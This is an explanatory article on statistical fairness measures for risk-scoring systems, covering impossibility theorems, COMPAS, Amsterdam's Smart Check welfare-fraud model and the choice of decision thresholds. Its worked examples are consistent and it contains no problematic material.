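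Critics had objected that ProPublica set the threshold too low. Chouldechova found that a large gap remained at a higher threshold, and also among people with few previous offences. After she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

### Why equal reliability produces unequal error rates

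Chouldechova showed that both sides' figures follow from the same arithmetic. Take a group of n people with base rate p. The number of true positives is TPR × p × n, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × n. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true positives, so

(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = false positives ÷ true positives = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p].

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

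FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR.

For group A this is (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (60 ÷ 320) × 0.8 = 10%, as it should be. Suppose the office wants flags to be as reliable in group B as in group A, while still catching 80% of the fraud. Only the base rate differs, so B's false positive rate must be (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (60 ÷ 320) × 0.8 = 3.75%, which means 30 needless investigations in B instead of 80. An honest member of A would then be 2.7 times as likely as an honest member of B to be needlessly investigated.

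If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must differ. The one exception is a system that never flags an honest person, since PPV is then 100% and both false positive rates are zero.

The identity also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates came from base rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. By the identity, that ratio is the product of 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the true positive rates, and 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants. If the PPV and true positive rate had been the same for both groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend would still have been 1.63 times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend, and the developer could not have removed that part of the gap while keeping both measures equal.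 The rest of the gap arose mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Chouldechova lists three measures that a designer can choose to leave unequal: the true positive rate, the false positive rate or the PPV. Letting true positive rates differ can mean missing many more cases in one group. To match white defendants' PPV and false positive rate among Black defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. In the welfare example, this option cannot work at group A's PPV. With 80 false positives in group B, even a model that caught all 200 fraudulent members would have a PPV of only 71%. The office would have to lower group A's PPV instead. It could match B's 67% by catching just 30% of the fraud in A.

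In some cases Chouldechova would rather let the PPVs differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Flags would then be less reliable for one group, but innocent people in both groups would be equally likely to be flagged.

### The theorem about scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about the scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions, stated here as they apply to the welfare office.

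1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. Honest people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Fraudulent people have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of honest people in a group and y the average score of fraudulent people. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranged, this is

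x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If the two groups have the same x and y but a different p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every fraudulent person then scores 1 and every honest person scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If prediction is imperfect, at least one average must differ between the groups. For example, if fraudulent people average 0.7 in both groups, honest people must average 0.2 in A and 0.075 in B.

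With equal base rates, scores can meet all three conditions at once, but this isn't guaranteed. An office could meet them by giving everyone the same score, equal to the base rate, although the scores would be useless for finding fraud. The theorem applies to any scores, whether a caseworker or a computer produces them.

Calibrated scores can go together with equal error rates at a single threshold, though people sometimes think the theorem rules this out. Suppose the welfare office gives everyone it now flags a score of 0.84 in group A and 0.67 in group B, and everyone else 0.13 in A and 0.05 in B. These scores are the actual fraud rates among those people, so they are calibrated within each group. A threshold of 0.6 flags the same people as before, so equalized odds still holds. But the average scores of fraudulent people are 0.70 in A and 0.54 in B, and those of honest people are 0.20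 in A and 0.11 in B. This difference may not matter much if the office uses only the flag. It matters more if a judge sees the scores and gives longer sentences to people with higher ones.

### Demographic parity against equalized odds

The share of a group that the office flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalized odds holds, the groups share the same TPR and FPR, so the difference between their flagging rates is

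(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR).

For the welfare office, this is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points, the gap between 38% and 24%. Bargh and colleagues use this algebra to show that demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only when the base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the system does no better than a lottery.

Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that decides which mortgage applications to examine further. Among the applicants, 33% of experienced workers would repay on time, but only 10% of young workers would. The bank can examine 30% of the applications from each group and include 70% of those who would repay in both. It then examines 10% of the experienced applicants who would not repay, but 26% of the young ones. An auditor who checked only demographic parity would miss this difference in error rates. An auditor could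 also find unequal selection rates at a bank whose error rates were equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at base rates before they rely on demographic parity, and they criticise Dutch guidance for recommending it without mentioning error rates.

Garg and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal PPV can both hold, but only if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. Since fraud is twice as common in group A, the office would have to catch half as large a share of the fraud in A as in B. The table compares the present office with three alternatives. Figures separated by a slash are for A and B, in that order.

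| | Present office | Equal PPV, same TPR | Equal PPV and demographic parity | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 38% / 24% | 38% / 19% | 20% / 20% | 31% / 31% |
| TPR | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 40% / 80% | 31% / 31% |
| FPR | 10% / 10% | 10% / 3.75% | 6.7% / 5% | 31% / 31% |
| PPV | 84% / 67% | 84% / 84% | 80% / 80% | 40% / 20% |
| Fraudulent claimants caught, out of 600 | 480 | 480 | 320 | 186 |
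| Honest claimants investigated, out of 1,400 | 140 | 90 | 80 | 434 |

The lottery selects as many people for investigation as the present office does and meets both demographic parity and equalized odds, but it catches less than half as much fraud and selects three times as many honest people. The office with equal PPV and demographic parity investigates fewer honest people than the present one, but it misses 160 more fraudulent claimants, all in group A.

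The office with equal PPV and the same TPR is at least as good as the present one on both counts of harm. It spares 50 honest people in group B and makes nobody in group A worse off. It needs a more accurate model for group B, because raising B's threshold would also let more fraud through. But if such a model existed, using it would violate equalized odds. To restore equality without improving the model for A, the office would have to investigate those 50 honest people. Reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off is called levelling down.

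The choice of fairness measure also affects how much accuracy is lost. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite a proof that under demographic parity the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For the welfare office that difference is 20 percentage points, so any model that satisfies demographic parity would make at least 200 mistakes in 2,000 cases. Requiring equal error rates doesn't force any mistakes, since a perfect model meets that requirement. Dai and Xiao also cite studies in which developers made error rates equal or nearly equal with almost no loss of accuracy.

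### Nearly equal

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few agencies would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) asked how often a system could come close to equality on several measures at once. They used five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes tests in Bangladesh, and the American Community Survey. These gave them 32 combinations of an outcome to predict and a way of dividing people into groups, such as loan default by sex.

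For each combination, the researchers looked for a selection of people whose false positive rate, false negative rate (one minus the TPR) and PPV were all nearly equal across groups. They counted a rate as nearly equal if it was between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. They also required that fairness not lower the overall PPV, which they set at 70%. They found such a selection, for at least one selection size, in 29 of the 32 combinations.

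The three failures were poor results in Ukrainian by sex, poor results in German by town or country, and loan default by education. Failure depended on more than the size of the gap in base rates. The gap was 18 points for the German exam, which failed, but 21 points for long journeys to work by race, which passed. Base rates in the journey data were closer to 50%, where the researchers generally found more room for fair selections. Dividing people more finely, such as by race and sex together, tends to widen these gaps and leave less room for fair selections.

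These results show that fair selections exist, but not that anyone can find them in practice. Bell and colleagues searched using the true outcomes, which a real model has to predict. They acknowledge that finding a model that makes fair selections is a separate problem.

The tolerance is also generous. The welfare office just misses it, because B's PPV is 0.79 times A's. If the office investigated 77 honest people in group B instead of 80, the ratio would reach 0.80 and all three measures would pass. Yet 32% of the flags in group B would be wrong, compared with 16% in group A. An auditor who compared the shares of wrong flags would find a twofold difference, even though the shares of correct flags would count as nearly equal.

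Measuring gaps as differences instead of ratios can also hide large relative gaps when rates are small. In the theoretical part of their study, Bell and colleagues allowed gaps of five percentage points and found many possible solutions where base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20. With that tolerance, the welfare office would pass if it cut needless investigations in group B from 80 to 41. The false positive rates would then be 10% in A and 5.1% in B, so honest people in A would run nearly twice the risk. The researchers give a similar warning about small rates, so they used ratios for the real datasets.

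These results are consistent with those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must get closer to equal or the scores must get closer to perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues found so much room to satisfy the measures together because they allowed gaps far from zero.

### When the records are wrong

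Equal true or false positive rates, equal PPV and calibration all rely on knowing who really has the property. ProPublica could observe only who was arrested and charged, not who reoffended. Chouldechova points out that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as non-reoffenders probably did commit another crime. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

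A variation on the welfare example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose 40% of each group commits fraud, but half of the fraud in group B is never discovered, whether or not the model flags it. In each group, the model flags 80% of the people who commit fraud and 10% of the honest people, so it treats the two groups identically.

| Group B | True figures | Figures in the records |
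|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 27.5% |
| PPV | 84% | 42% |

Of the 220 apparent false positives in group B, 160 are fraudsters whom the investigators failed to catch. An auditor who trusted the records would wrongly conclude that the office was unfairly targeting honest people in that group. This kind of error can also hide a real difference between the groups.

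How serious this is depends on the outcome. A bank usually knows whether a borrower repaid, so Bargh and colleagues regard such data as fairly objective. They are more cautious about records of human decisions, such as past hiring, where the label may only show whom earlier managers liked. Demographic parity uses no labels, which is a good argument for it where the records are poor. But it does not reveal the true base rates, and the office would still need those to tell whether equal flagging meant unequal error rates.

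Even accurate records don't show why the base rates differ. One group may default on loans more often because its wages are lower, and its wages may be lower because of discrimination. Bargh and colleagues suggest tackling such causes directly, as do Bell and colleagues, because the conflict between the measures disappears as the base rates converge. That is more a job for a government than for a software developer, and it could take decades.

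### Does fairness require any of these measures?

Some philosophers think a system can violate these measures without being unfair to anyone. In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden published a thought experiment about coins, which is simplified here with new numbers. Two rooms hold 100 people each, and each person has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, either 80% or 20%. Room 1 has 50 coins of each kind. Room 2 has 20 of the 80% coins and 80 of the 20% coins. A forecaster reads the labels and predicts heads for every 80% coin.

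Nobody could make better predictions, and the forecaster ignores which room a person is in. But in room 1, about 50 coins land tails, and the forecaster had predicted heads for 10 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. In room 2, about 68 land tails, and the forecaster was wrong about 4, a rate of 6%. The rates are very unequal, but it is hard to see whom the forecaster has wronged. Hedden concluded that of the main statistical measures, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

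This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness, but it is less useful for judging a real fraud detector. The forecaster knows each coin's exact chance, while a welfare office estimates risk from incomplete data that may be worse for one group. The example also leaves out the decades of discrimination that can shape differences between real groups. Unequal error rates may still be a reason to check for worse data or the effects of discrimination.

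The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates on other grounds. She is concerned with whether a system balances wrongly punishing people against wrongly letting them off differently depending on their group. One way to check is to divide the number of false positives by the number of false negatives in each group. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants, so the tool produced about twice as many false positives per missed reoffender among Black defendants. The welfare office also does badly on this test, with ratios of 0.75 in group A and 2 in group B, even though it satisfies equalized odds. Equal error rates produce a higher ratio in B because B has more honest people and fewer fraudulent ones. It is therefore doubtful that the higher ratio shows the office cares less about honest people in B, since the base rates alone could explain it.

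Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, accept that fairness does not always require equal error rates, and argue that it does not always require calibration either. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which by their definition involves treating members of one social group worse than others. They argue that a recommendation system is unfair if its scores mean different things for two groups and people in one group can expect to be worse off for relying on them. But when a decision-maker uses scores that are not calibrated between groups, the lack of calibration may, in their view, be harmless if the groups have equal false positive and false negative rates, because neither group is then worse off.

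Their conclusion depends on that definition of unfairness, as they acknowledge. Someone who thinks it is unfair in itself to hold two people to different standards of evidence will not be satisfied by equal outcomes. But in practice an evaluator can use their approach to ask who ends up worse off, and how, when a particular measure is unequal. If the harm is a needless fraud investigation, this suggests comparing false positive rates. For a loan or a place on a training course, it suggests comparing true positive rates, because the people harmed are the good candidates whom the system passes over.

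Dai and Xiao would keep all the measures, even those that contradict each other. They argue that people hold different ideas of fairness, and that dropping a measure silences those who care about it. They also think several measures together describe fairness better than any one of them. They want developers to state how large a gap they will tolerate on each measure, rather than demand exact equality, and to record whose values each measure represents.

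They also claim that training a model on conflicting goals at once makes it more reliable on new data, but the evidence for this is weaker. One of their main examples is a vision model that learned to label objects and judge distances at the same time, which provides little evidence about training a model on two measures of fairness.

Reporting several measures takes little work once an agency has the counts, and it would have avoided part of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Setting tolerances is harder, because a wider tolerance on one measure allows a narrower one on another, and different groups benefit from each. Even if the welfare office published every figure in this section, it would still have to decide whether to change its threshold for group B.

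## How Amsterdam chose a fairness measure for its welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department had to choose between these measures for Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications and pick out those most likely to contain serious errors or fraud. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

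### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. It scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses, and sent every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The features did not include gender, nationality or age.

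The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and the city's documents, and its report *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the city's aims. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. The first two aims amount to a lower harm rate, since fewer and better-chosen investigations mean fewer needless ones.

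The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation and that could fit an application without fraud. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. An honest applicant with confusing paperwork could therefore count as a true positive, and a measure based on false positives would leave out the burden of the investigation on that person.

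### One model, four comparisons

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people who did not need investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

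Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so an auditor who looked only at the false discovery rate (one minus the PPV) would have concluded that the model was biased against the Dutch. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The false positive share was 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, and the FPR was 1.70 times as high.

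The base rates can be calculated from the last two rows. Both rows show wrong flags, the first as a share of the whole group and the second as a share of the people who did not need investigating. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the group that did not need investigating, and the remainder is the base rate. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%, so the base rate was about 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40%, so it was about 60%. The true positive rates were 44% and 59%.

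By Chouldechova's identity, these base rates alone would have made the FPR 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The effects of the unequal PPVs and true positive rates nearly cancelled each other out.

That doesn't show the model is unbiased, because the base rates came from caseworkers' judgements. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more fraud for that group. The base rates were also far too high for ordinary applicants. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

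### Why the city counted wrong flags across the whole group

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. Needless investigations can be stressful or even traumatic, and they can delay money that people need, so the city wanted each group to carry an equal burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. That seems right, because if the model flags a large number of people in a group, it can wrongly flag many of them even when its flags are quite reliable, as it did with non-Dutch applicants.

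The false positive share is also easier to calculate. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers, recommends it when an agency knows little about the people it did not flag. In Smart Check's first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Their review was enough to calculate a false positive share. Calculating an FPR also requires someone to judge the applications the model did not flag.

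A drawback of this measure is that equal false positive shares mean unequal FPRs when base rates differ, because the share equals the FPR multiplied by one minus the base rate. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the FPR would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Among people who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants would have been about a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants.

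This drawback almost disappears with realistic base rates. If 7% of one group and 10% of the other needed investigating, equal false positive shares would produce FPRs within about 3% of each other. The city's choice was therefore defensible for screening ordinary applications. But on data from past investigations, the same measure could make a model look fair even though blameless non-Dutch applicants had a clearly higher risk of being flagged.

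### Reweighting the training data

The first model did badly on the city's measure. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

Amsterdam used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described the standard version in 2012. It takes the number of cases with a given label that a group would have if the label were unrelated to the group, and divides it by the actual number to get the weight for those cases. Suppose the data hold 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 400 of the Western and 600 of the non-Western applicants investigation-worthy.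 If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 500 investigation-worthy cases. Each investigation-worthy Western case therefore gets a weight of 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 500 ÷ 600 = 0.83. For the remaining cases, the weights are the other way round. Amsterdam shifted its weights in these directions. After such a change, features that only hint at nationality are much less useful to a model for predicting the labels.

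Reweighting corrects for caseworkers' bias if that bias produced the difference in labels, but it trains the model on a false pattern if the difference was real. The old investigations do not show which is the case. Reweighting also affects the false positive share only indirectly, by changing the link between group and label, so the city had to repeat its test to see whether the change had worked.

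By the city's measure, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model balanced by nationality might still discriminate against, for example, migrant women.

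### Does every gain on one measure cost another?

Lighthouse Reports makes a common overstatement when it calls this kind of result "mathematically guaranteed" and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias by one definition always means more by another. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the impossibility theorems rule out meeting all the measures exactly, but a system can still move closer to equality on all of them at once.

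The first model's figures are enough to show this. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the model correctly flagged 209 Dutch and 354 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged 137 and 177. With the same base rates, a hypothetical, more accurate model might correctly flag 260 and 354, and wrongly flag 130 and 150. The figures below give Dutch applicants first, then non-Dutch applicants.

| | First model | More accurate model |
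|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% / 53.0% | 39.0% / 50.4% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 29.8% |
| False positive share | 13.7% / 17.7% | 13.0% / 15.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% / 43.9% | 24.5% / 37.2% |

Every gap between the two groups shrinks, whether measured as a difference or a ratio, and fewer people in each group are investigated needlessly, so both fairness and safety improve.

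Some of the fairness measures can improve together even without a better model. Legality aside, a higher threshold for non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the first model's gaps in flagging, false positive share and FPR, and probably widened only the gap in false discovery rates. Amsterdam did face a trade-off when it reweighted its data. But a team that assumes improving one measure always worsens another has little reason to look for a model that avoids the trade-off.

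### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city began a pilot of the reweighted model on real applications. Accounts of its start date range from April to June, and the model processed nearly 1,600 applications before the pilot ended that summer. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the share that proved warranted hardly rose.

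The threshold probably caused the extra investigations. Suppose 7% of ordinary applications need investigating and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants still hold. The model would then flag 27% of applications, and nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The real false positive rate was probably lower, because even the blameless people in the training data had looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate. Still, a threshold that suits data in which half the cases need investigating will be too low when few do. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

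The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a research site run by the city, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight on performance because it has published the counts behind it, but those counts came from the city. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred officials from sharing individual records, so they ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned only totals. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly.

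"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women against 80 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figures would be 195 and 160, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. A pilot of this size was large enough to detect that the model was flagging too many people, but too small to prove that it treated men and women equally. It would provide even less evidence about smaller groups, such as migrant women.

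Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### The caseworkers were biased too

Amsterdam also tested its human screening for bias, which few agencies do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as was the model in the pilot. The first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, but the reweighted one looked better. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

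The pilot could not confirm this. Staff checked the applications that the model flagged, but the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no independent human decisions on the same applications for comparison. The city could only compare the pilot with earlier periods, when different people were applying. A better design would have had caseworkers screen a random sample of the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

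When the project ended, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", since the old process had biases of its own. His objection is a good one, because the city required certainty that the model would not discriminate, which no pilot could have provided, yet continued with a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. But the caseworkers' bias doesn't justify using the model. In the pilot, the model led to more investigations with little gain in accuracy, which would have been a sufficient reason to stop.

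### Choosing a measure, step by step

The first step is to identify the harm. The City of Amsterdam's handbook includes a decision tree, adapted from the University of Chicago's Aequitas toolkit, for choosing whether to compare false positives or false negatives. The choice depends on whether the system punishes people or helps them.

The next step is to decide whose risk to compare, which determines the denominator. For a punitive system, the tree has three options. An agency can divide the number of wrong flags by the number of people in the group, as Amsterdam did, by the number flagged, or by the number it should have left alone. The third option gives the false positive rate (FPR), the risk that a blameless applicant will be flagged. An agency that chooses the first option because it lacks data should at least estimate the base rates and calculate the FPRs its choice implies.

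Writing the fraction out helps because the names are easy to confuse. The handbook itself labels the formula for the share flagged as positive predictive value, and the formula for positive predictive value as equalized odds. A developer who copied the second formula would calculate how reliable the flags were and report it as a comparison of error rates.

The tree also directs developers who don't trust their labels to counterfactual fairness. The handbook assumes that most datasets have trustworthy labels. Smart Check's labels arguably weren't trustworthy, because they rested on caseworkers' subjective judgements, and in that case all three fractions are suspect. A second expert could have labelled a sample of cases without seeing the first label, which would have given some idea of how bad the problem was.

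Next, the agency compares the system with the process it would replace, using the same fraction and the same kind of applicants. Finally, the agency has to decide how large a gap it will accept. The handbook advises settling this with the people affected, though it says there is no widely accepted method for doing so. It also suggests showing them simulated results, which would have been useful here because people can debate a table of wrong flags under each measure much more easily than a definition.

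### An objection that no measure could answer

Amsterdam consulted people on benefits through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and, after two more meetings, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that the model threatened citizens' fundamental rights and that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

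The last point is a strong one, because at a base rate of 3%, about four in five flags would be wrong even with the imaginary welfare office's model, which catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. In Smart Check's defence, it was meant to find serious errors as well as fraud, and someone has to screen the applications anyway.

The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But the council's position was consistent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, accepted that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs and its own distrust of claimants instead. De Zwart asked why the city didn't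 build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

These objections concerned whether to build the model at all, so no choice of denominator could have met them. The council could influence which variables went into Smart Check but could not stop it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now tells project teams to be clear from the start about what participants can decide. The city abolished the council in January 2024 because, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly.

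### Letting affected people write the criteria

If a city goes ahead, it could let affected people define fairness instead of asking them to comment on a measure chosen by experts. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tested whether people without AI training could do this. They showed 18 participants a model that rated people's credit as good or bad, and asked each one what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard measures and helped the participants turn their ideas into tests, which they ran on the model straight away. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes.

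The participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 were standard measures used unchanged, eight combined standard measures, and six were new ways of comparing outcomes. The other 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions, and more than half of these banned the use of certain information, such as gender or whether someone owned a telephone. Participants also worried about groups that the law does not single out. One wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else. Most participants would tolerate a deviation of no more than 20% from perfect fairness.

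The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, even though the model used neither gender nor nationality. It would therefore have passed a ban on using those attributes, the most popular kind of fairness criterion. An agency that adopted such a ban would still need to compare outcomes across groups.

The study was small and covered only credit. Participants had just heard an explanation of the standard measures, which may have shaped what they came up with. Each person worked alone, so nobody had to reconcile different people's criteria, as a city would have to. Participants also worked from the premise that a bank would use the model, so anyone who shared the Participation Council's view had no obvious way to express it.

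## How a threshold trades safety against fairness in police face searches

Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56, which was probably too low a threshold for ordinary applicants. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and once an agency has decided that, it can find the threshold with a short calculation. UK police faced a similar choice in 2024, when tests showed that their face-search tool produced more false matches for women and for Black and Asian people. They raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later.

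### The threshold that does least harm

Let p be the probability that a claimant has committed fraud. Let c_FP be the cost of investigating an honest person and c_FN the cost of missing a fraudulent one. If the welfare office investigates, it makes a mistake only if the claimant is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the claimant alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Investigating is the better choice when p × c_FN is greater than (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to

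p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. Of five claimants who each have a 20% chance of having committed fraud, about four are honest, and four false alarms are as bad as one miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The formula also works backwards, because every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. The imaginary welfare office investigates everyone who scores above 0.6, which makes sense only if a needless investigation is 1.5 times as bad as a missed fraud.

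All this assumes that the score is a real probability. Smart Check's scores probably overstated the risk for ordinary applicants. A face search score measures how alike two photographs are, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that they show the same person.

### One threshold or several

The formula has no term for group, so if the two costs are the same for everyone, the best threshold is too. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved this for US courts deciding whom to detain before trial. They gave each prevented violent crime a value of 1 and each detention a cost of c, and showed that a court does best by detaining everyone whose risk of violent crime is above c.

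A court that uses different risk thresholds for two groups can always prevent more violent crime without detaining more people. Suppose it detains white defendants whose risk is above 10% and Black defendants whose risk is above 20%. It will detain some white defendants with a 12% risk and release some Black defendants with an 18% risk. Detaining one of these Black defendants instead of one of these white defendants would prevent an average of 0.06 more violent crimes. The court can keep making such swaps until the thresholds are equal.

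Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group, because the groups' risks are distributed differently. This can be true even when the base rates are equal, because one group may have more people at both very high and very low risk, and therefore more members above a high threshold.

To estimate how much equality would reduce safety, the researchers used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race, and counted a defendant as dangerous if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. Every policy they compared detained 30% of defendants.

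| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

For every 100 violent crimes that released defendants would commit under a single threshold, they would commit about 109 if the court had to detain the same share of each race. But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

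These figures are nearly a decade old and cover one county, and some of the inputs are doubtful. Like ProPublica, the researchers could count only arrests, and uneven policing may have led the model to underestimate the risk from white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought this less serious for violent crime, because the racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' reports. They also assumed that every detention does the same harm, although jailing a child's only carer probably does more harm than jailing someone with no dependants. And they counted only immediate effects, not what years of unequal detention might do to a neighbourhood. The proof is still valid, but the 9% figure could be quite different with other inputs.

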